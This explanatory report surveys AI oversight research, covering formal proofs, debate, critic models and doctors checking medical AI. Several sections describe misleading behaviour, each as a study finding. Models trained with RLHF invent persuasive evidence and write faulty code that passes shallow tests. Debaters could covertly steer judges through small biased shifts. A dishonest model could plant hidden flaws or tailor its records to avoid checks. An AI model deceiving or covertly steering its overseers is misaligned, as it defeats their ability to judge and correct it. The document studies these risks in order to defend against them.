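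The Lean checks don't cover guides like this. According to Torres, researchers found that the Lean proof published with one of OpenAI's results on fluids doesn't match the written proof. In such a case, the theorem can be right even if the paper's argument has a gap.

A readable proof can also be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Another mathematician had already spent months on it, but readers with AI models told Vakil of problems within about eight hours, as Torres notes. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

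### Proofs about software

Formal proofs can also show that a program behaves as it should, as the one for con-leche does. Such a proof protects only against the failures that its authors chose to rule out. A program that has been proved unable to crash with a memory error, for example, can still give wrong answers. "No memory errors" is a convenient property to choose because it means much the same for every program. To prove that a program gives the right answers, somebody who knows what the program is for has to write down what the right answers are. If a library requests a program to calculate fines but forgets to mention its £5 maximum, the program can be proved to meet the request and still charge a borrower £8.

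Sometimes no such description exists. Python is one of the most widely used programming languages, but its manual gives little detail on unusual cases, so in practice the behaviour of CPython, the main program that runs it, defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. Claude then proved theorems about the copies, and a second AI agent reviewed the work. By November 2026 the project had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

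The theorems are about the Lean copies, so only the tests connect them to the real program. The theorems also depend on assumptions. CPython has a function that counts the numbers in a range, such as those from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and every proof about it assumes that the step is not zero. If another part of the program passed the function a step of zero, the proofs would not apply.

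## Experiments on whether people can check systems that know more than they do

A program can check every step of a Lean proof, so nobody has to understand the proof to verify it. No such program exists for most of what people ask AI to do. If a model recommends a treatment for a rare cancer, somebody has to judge the answer, and that person may know less about the subject than the model. **Scalable oversight** means methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them on the task being judged.

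### Is checking easier than doing?

Most of these methods are based on the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022).

Leike's first premise is that it holds in most fields. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers compare phones they could never build. Leike's main example from research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it between them. Yet in an experiment, review committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. This is less impressive than it sounds. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree

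0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of the time. Reviewers do notice something real for about 1% of the effort, but they also miss a lot.

The second premise is that AI can help with the checking. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that it is much easier to decide whether a reported bug is real than to find the bug. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws when a model suggested criticisms.

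If both premises hold, people with AI help can mark work that they couldn't do themselves, and developers can use those marks to train models on harder tasks. Leike needs this to work only until people can supervise AI systems that do alignment research (research on getting AI to behave as intended). Those systems would then help with the rest of that research.

The AI researcher Jason Wei drew a related conclusion about training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that make training easier:

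- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- The checker can handle many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The checker can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Formal proofs meet most of these conditions, which helps explain why AI has done so well at them. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and some claims take much longer to test than to make. Wei's example is a claim about a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to evaluate.

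Leike also gives exceptions, such as that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Deliberately hidden flaws are a bigger worry. An AI could plant a weakness in another model by controlling the random numbers used in that model's training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks such blind spots are normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that thorough research into a random object in his house would usually reveal flaws he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem, because they won't know what to look for.

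In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth adds an example from computer science. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

One reader replied that a customer can reject any program that is too hard to check and ask for a clearer one. This reader had looked at entries to a contest for harmful code that looks innocent, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. Another reader objected that confirming problems one by one never shows that none are left.

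A reviewer can reject bad work by confirming a flaw that a critic reports. To approve work as safe, the reviewer also needs some reason to think that the critic has found and reported every serious flaw. Researchers can measure how often people recognise flaws, with and without help.

### How often people accepted wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with RLHF or a similar method. People then judged, without help, answers the models gave before and after the training.

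For the reading task, the researchers recruited 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each judge saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

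| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments that human judges of the same task would accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Answers that visitors to the Arena website would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Programs that pass the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first and last rows show rises of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. In the first reading experiment, the share of all judgements that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing.

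The students put slightly more effort into programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds on them, compared with 540, and writing slightly more tests. But they typically tested a few simple inputs, and the trained model's faulty programs could pass all of these tests. The programs were also harder to read. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument.

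The experiment doesn't show that people would make these mistakes if they had more time. The judges had three minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare weaker and stronger judges, or test whether feedback more detailed than "right" or "wrong" would hold up better.

The training had a more serious problem. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's training code and found that it cut off each story after a few hundred tokens. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so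 sounding persuasive was almost the only way to improve the score.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena version with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. This time training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the part with human judges. In the programming version, the training program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

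One of the original researchers replied that they withheld the story deliberately, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had verified quotations. The criticism doesn't affect the measurements of people, so Wen and colleagues still have good evidence that hurried judges accept wrong answers from a model that has learned to persuade, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues think the danger is real but the reported effects are probably much too large.

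### How debate works

If one model can persuade a person of a wrong answer, a second model might help them see the mistake. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks one winner, the system that said the most true and useful things.

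A long sum shows why this could help. Suppose System A claims that eight invoices add up to £182, and System B says this is wrong. The judge doesn't have time to add them up, so System A has to give a subtotal for each half of the invoices. System B picks the subtotal it disputes, and System A splits that one in the same way.

| Round | System A's figures | What System B disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices 1–4: £81. Invoices 5–8: £101 | Invoices 5–8 |
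| 2 | Invoices 5–6: £40. Invoices 7–8: £61 | Invoices 7–8 |
| 3 | Invoice 7: £40. Invoice 8: £21 | Invoice 8 |

The judge looks at invoice 8, sees that it is for £11, and rules against System A. Apart from this, the judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up to the one before, such as 81 + 101 = 182. If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too, so System A can't avoid being caught. If the total had been right, System B would have had no false figure to point to.

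Each round halves the number of invoices in dispute, so *n* invoices take log₂ *n* rounds. A million invoices take about 20 rounds, and the judge still looks at only one invoice. Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a count of the prime numbers below a very large number.

Irving and colleagues also describe the gain in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they need. A judge who can only check a proposed answer can deal with problems in the class NP, by asking whether some answer *x* passes the check. In a debate, the judge in effect asks whether there is a statement *x* such that, whatever reply *y* the opponent makes, there is a further reply *z*, and so on, that wins. With enough rounds and perfect play, this covers the class PSPACE, which is believed to be much larger and includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number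 of turns. They call this an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and no real system plays perfectly.

Ordinary arguments don't split into parts as neatly as sums do. In another of their examples, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that each side chose as decisive, not every argument about the two places.

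For debate between AI systems to favour the truth, it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it is. In their small experiment, the judge was an image-recognition program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose the pixels.

### Debates with human judges

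In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) first used people as debaters because they expected skilled humans to argue better than the AI of the time. All 19 participants were at New York University, and 12 of them were undergraduates on the debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could quote short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge decided when to end the debate.

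In the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to one adviser. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges in 40% of cases. Debates were about a third shorter than conversations with an adviser.

Debate made no detectable difference when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 was bad at lying, so judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the correct one (74%). It also repeated quotations.

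A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a clearer result from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the newer GPT-4 Turbo, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. They trained 30 judges and kept the best 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

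| Experiment | Who argued | Judges right after a debate | Judges right with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |

In the last row, debate cuts the judges' mistakes from 22% to 12%. Part of the advantage comes from the experiment making the adviser lie half the time, much more often than a company would tolerate in a product. The 60% is also easy to beat, since those judges had no help.

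Khan and colleagues then made the systems more persuasive, this time with AI models as judges. The judges became less accurate when they heard from a single adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate, because in debates the persuasive systems gained more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. This supports Irving and colleagues' hope that the truth has an advantage in debate, at least when the judge can rely on the quotations.

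How sure the judges were matters as well. Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who ends up 80% sure of the right answer after three extra rounds scores −0.32 − 0.15 = −0.47. One who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores −6.64 before any deduction for rounds. Giving each answer 50% at the start scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, −1.24 with human advisers, and about −1.2 in both kinds of session with GPT-4. Judges in the last three settings were right at least 74% of the time, but they would have scored better on average by giving each answer 50% at the start, because they took too many rounds and were too confident when they were wrong.

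Some mistakes looked avoidable. In 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

### A gap in knowledge and a gap in ability

In these experiments, the debaters knew more than the judge only because the researchers hid the story from the judge. This is convenient because judges can't already know the fictional stories, and the researchers have reliable answers from people who read them in full. It also means a single quotation can settle a question. If one debater says the captain survived and the other quotes the sentence in which he dies, the judge understands that sentence as well as the debaters do.

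A gap in ability is different, because the judge could have all the evidence and still not understand it. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 is public, but quoting ten lines of it wouldn't settle a dispute for a judge who has never studied number theory. The debaters would also have to explain the mathematics, and the judge would have to decide whose explanation to believe. Michael and colleagues say it isn't clear how far their results apply to gaps in reasoning skill.

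In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with weaker AI models as judges, and added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But they did clearly better with debate than on their own only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, the results were mixed. AI judges may not behave like people, but these results are a good reason not to assume that the 88% accuracy on hidden stories would carry over to mathematics.

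*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a trial with judges who already held strong opinions, a group Michael and colleagues hadn't tested. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, and they assessed factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. Debate led to more accurate judgements in both groups, and people with mainstream views benefited more. Among mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and by 9.9% with a debate. People argue about these claims in real life, so the trial is closer to everyday use than one about science fiction, but the researchers still needed claims with known answers so that they could mark the judges' answers.

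### When nobody is honest, or everybody is

Debate works in the invoice example because System B can tell which half is wrong. In a long scientific argument, System B might detect that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, and a dishonest opponent can make that step harder to find. Researchers call this the **obfuscated arguments** problem. Debate also needs at least one system to argue for the truth, and people may have no good reason to trust either.

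*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an honest debater. The method depends on saving an AI model's state, asking it a question, then restoring the saved state and asking a different question, which people can't do with a human expert. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

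Suppose a model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and concludes that the company broke no law. This conclusion rests on many small judgements, such as whether a particular email offers a bribe. A lawyer could make any of these judgements but doesn't have time to make them all. The method has two parts:

1. The model works out a full record of its small judgements and how they lead to its conclusion. A program checks that the record is consistent by asking for a few pieces of it, and rewinds the model before each question.
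2. The program picks some of the small judgements at random, and the lawyer makes the same judgements independently.

This works only if the conclusion is **robust**, which means that changing a small share of the judgements wouldn't change it. Say that share is 5%. If the model's conclusion is wrong but its record is consistent, more than 5% of the judgements in the record must be wrong. The chance that 60 random checks find at least one of them is then at least

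1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

and this is the same for a hundred pages as for a million. Without rewinding, a dishonest model could make up its record as it went along, giving the correct judgement whenever the lawyer was about to check one.

Many conclusions aren't robust. If a contract is void because of one forged signature, a random sample will probably miss it. The method also fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the rewinding doesn't reach. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, an image-recognition program took the lawyer's place. The checker consulted it a median of about 76 times, even when the full calculation needed 67 million consultations. But when the full calculation needed fewer than about seven million, running it directly was faster. With human judges, who take minutes over each judgement, the method would save time on much smaller calculations, but the researchers haven't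 tried this.

A debate can also go wrong even when every statement is true and the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose one that serves some other purpose. For example, a system arguing correctly that a drug lowers blood pressure could pick studies that also lead the judge to trust the manufacturer, even though nobody has examined whether the manufacturer is trustworthy.

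Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a mathematical model of debate. A debater reports a series of probabilities and shifts each one by too little for the opponent to win a challenge. The direction of each shift carries information about a second question that the debate isn't meant to address. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to have the opponent look for shifts that persist over many rounds, which gives the judge more work.

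Their result concerns how much information the judge receives, not whether it would sway a person, and they ran no trial with people. But in Anthropic's trial, professional analysts mostly chose whichever option their AI agent had been assigned to favour, which suggests that people are easy to steer in this way. The experiments with human judges wouldn't have detected such steering, because they measured only verdicts and confidence.

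### Critics and weak supervisors

A simpler method than debate is to have one model criticise another's work and let a person read the criticism. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), writes critiques of code. For naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found more bugs than the contractors but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

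This is good evidence for Leike's second premise, since people could use the model's criticisms and reject some of the false ones. It doesn't address the reader's worry about flaws that no critic mentions. Anthropic's automated code reviewer, for example, missed about two-thirds of the bugs that later caused incidents.

Another approach keeps the supervisor weak and relies on the stronger model to make up for it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a GPT-2-level model and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on its labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 performed much better than its supervisor. With a training adjustment that favoured its own confident answers over the labels, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was probably because GPT-4 could already do the tasks, so the labels mainly had to indicate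 which one was wanted. But without such adjustments GPT-4 fell well short of its full ability, and a strong model can also learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Anthropic's agents worked on this problem in April 2026.

A second model can also help flag wrong answers without any labels. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and measure how unlikely that answer is according to another model. On a broad test of knowledge, this score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% when they used the first model's own uncertainty. Guessing would give 50%. The second model didn't have to be the better one, and a model of similar size from another developer could work well. A second model is useful for the same reason that independent labellers are. All the models tested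 were small. The score also ranked the two answers wrongly in more than a quarter of comparisons, so it can help people decide what to check first but can't replace checking.

### Do AI companies use these methods?

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. A company could be using a method such as debate without saying so. Companies do use simpler forms of AI help. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to use models like CriticGPT in its work with human raters, and Anthropic has an automated code reviewer. But neither company has published a trial showing that its staff judge a stronger model's work more accurately with such help.

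Bodkin and colleagues also think that AI is likely to produce more output than people can check long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Debate does little to reduce this volume problem because, although it shortens the work of judging a hard question, somebody still has to read the transcript. Engineers at these companies already lack the time to read code they would understand.

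## Doctors who check medical AI in Sweden and Utah

When a radiologist misses a cancer on a breast scan, the woman is often diagnosed within a couple of years anyway, so researchers can later find out whether the scan was read correctly. A large Swedish trial used such follow-up to test a screening procedure that gives AI some of the radiologists' work. In Utah, doctors are checking an AI that prescribes acne treatments, and they will check fewer of its decisions as the pilot goes on.

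### How AI divided up the scans

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. This catches more cancers than a single reading but is hard to keep up where radiologists are scarce. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual two readings or to a procedure in which AI decided how many radiologists would read each scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and gives early results for the first 80,000 women.

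A program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists had to read each scan without the marks first.

| AI's risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
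|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The AI therefore removed the second radiologist's opinion from 92% of scans. A radiologist still looked at every scan and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. Radiologists could take difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together, and they could use information the AI didn't have. Of the 440 women they called back after a single reading, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump.

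The radiologists often overruled the AI. It flagged 490 women's scans as extremely high risk, and they were instructed to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists called back 189, of whom 136 had cancer. If the AI had made the decision alone, another 301 women would have been called back for tests. The early results came too soon to show whether any of those 301 developed cancer later.

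Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone, and all but one of the 16 taking part qualified. A clinic with less experienced staff might not get the same results.

### What two years of follow-up showed

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which covers the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear scan. The table combines their figures with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and the trial's count of readings.

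| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With the AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. Assuming a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, Lång and colleagues estimated from the early results that the AI had already saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's reading time.

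ecancer also says that AI reduced cancers between screenings by 12%. The trial doesn't establish this, because a difference of 11 women could easily be chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up in the next two years, which suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced that soon. Some of the other 65 would probably have surfaced later, and finding them early may have helped. Others may never have caused harm, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need.

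In the early results, radiologists using AI found 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 without it. Some cancers of this kind never become dangerous. But radiologists using AI also found more invasive cancers (184 compared with 165), so harmless cancers probably don't explain the whole gain. Follow-up can show when a radiologist wrongly cleared a woman, but once doctors have treated a cancer, nobody can observe whether it would have become dangerous. The trial didn't measure unnecessary treatment or deaths from breast cancer.

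Other countries have reported similar gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Denmark's programme had fewer false alarms with AI and found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 7.0 without it. In a German study of 463,094 women, the figures were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so the Swedish trial remains the better evidence.

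### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the regulator in that field agrees. The office has used this power to let an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams to adults without a doctor's visit. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

The AI uses photographs of the face and answers to a fixed questionnaire, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it has to turn away certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

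Doctors check less as the pilot goes on, but published accounts differ on the details. The table compares ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The latter may describe the state's general rules for such pilots rather than Nolla's exact schedule.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
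|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. | Two doctors independently approve every prescription. |
| 2 | The AI prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. | Doctors review decisions weekly. To get this far, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed safety rules across hundreds of cases. |
| 3 | A doctor reviews a sample every week. | Doctors audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month. |

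From the second stage on, patients already have the cream when a doctor reviews the decision, so the doctor can find a mistake but can't prevent it. This is easier to accept for acne cream than for heart drugs. The state office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

Each prescription still carries a doctor's name and licence, even if no doctor has read it. Utah's agreement with the company (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. This gives an injured patient somebody to sue, but it doesn't make mistakes easier to notice.

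### What a run of clean checks proves

Suppose a doctor checks the first 100 prescriptions and finds no errors. If the AI's true error rate is 3%, the chance of finding none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 100 clean checks are good evidence that the rate is below about 3%, but it could still be 1% or 2%. Statisticians call this 95% confidence, because a rate above the limit would have produced at least one error at least 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a good approximation of the limit, except for very small samples.

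| Checks with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

If the AI went on to write 100,000 prescriptions, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 600 mistakes.

The small numbers matter because a safety rule is tested only when someone it should stop uses the app. If 2% of applicants are pregnant, 500 applications include about ten from pregnant women. The AI could turn away all ten and still have a true failure rate of up to 26% for pregnant applicants.

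Utah had a version of this problem in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. At first, doctors had to check 250 renewals in total before the AI could act alone. Spread equally across ten groups of drugs, that would have been only 25 checks per group. The state now requires 250 for each group. After that, doctors check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

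A 10% sample is good at measuring common errors and bad at catching rare ones. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, and one of them is dangerous. A monthly audit of 100 has a 10% chance of including it. The chance that a year of audits misses all 12 dangerous prescriptions is

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

Utah has other ways to find these. Companies must report severe harm within 24 hours and then go back to having a doctor check everything. But somebody first has to notice the harm and connect it to the prescription.

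The calculation also assumes that the AI stays the same. If the company updates the model in January, 500 checks that found no errors in the autumn are weak evidence about the new version. They are also weak evidence about how the AI handles a new kind of patient, such as people who join after an advertising campaign. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the scans from the Swedish trial to test later versions of the AI against known outcomes.

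The calculation also assumes that the doctor recognises every error. A doctor who notices only half of them could find none in 100 checks even if the true error rate were as high as 6%. If a photograph shows a rash that isn't acne but looks like it to both the AI and doctors, a second doctor will miss the error too.

Utah's 95% standard measures agreement with doctors, who can be wrong. Physicians gave conflicting verdicts on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases they marked, but agreement should be easier when the AI can choose only from a short list of creams.

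### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, and intervene or override it when necessary. They must also stay alert to **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

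These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe, because officials can point to the person in charge of checking them. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use a system.

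The Swedish trial measured how radiologists and AI performed together, which is the sort of evidence Green asks for. Article 14 doesn't require such evidence, so a hospital could give a radiologist an override button and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether the radiologist catches the AI's mistakes.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments that have measured this. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

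| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong, which shows that experience gives only partial protection. The figures don't measure how often radiologists are misled at work, because real screening software makes far fewer mistakes than this fake one and no patient's health depended on the answers.

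AI can mislead people by failing to flag a cancer, too. In another experiment, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 scans with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI mistakes.

Warning people about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But Article 14 relies on overseers staying alert to automation bias, and all the doctors in the trial had far more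 preparation than a warning on a screen would provide.

People also follow bad advice from other people. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, it did about the same damage whether they attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. In the Swedish trial's usual procedure, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, so the trial compared the AI with a human check that had a similar weakness.

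Hiding the AI's opinion until the radiologists have given theirs can reduce the bias. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study that did this, with AI as an independent third reader. This method still requires two radiologists to read every scan. Lång and colleagues chose to show the scores because they wanted to influence the radiologists. They expected a high score to make a radiologist look harder and a low one to prevent false alarms. False alarms didn't increase, but the researchers warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once they believe it is safe.

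### When people and AI do better together

The Swedish results and the experiments with wrong advice can both be right. In a made-up example, a screening programme has 100 cancers to find, and the AI flags 90 of them. Without AI, radiologists find 75% of those 90 and 70% of the other ten. With AI, they find 90% of the flagged cancers but only 40% of the others:

Without AI: 67.5 + 7 = 74.5 cancers

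With AI: 81 + 4 = 85 cancers

The AI makes the radiologists much worse at finding the cancers it misses, but it misses few, so they find more overall. If it flagged fewer than two-thirds of the cancers, they would find more without it.

People working with AI often do better than people alone, but not always better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

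A likely reason is that the person has to know when to accept the AI's answer. Someone who is better than the AI at a task can usually recognise its mistakes, but someone who is worse will reject some of its correct answers and accept some of its wrong ones.

A trial of GPT-4 with 50 doctors fits this pattern. On difficult written cases, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the form of the advice matters. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the trial used a model that is now several generations old.

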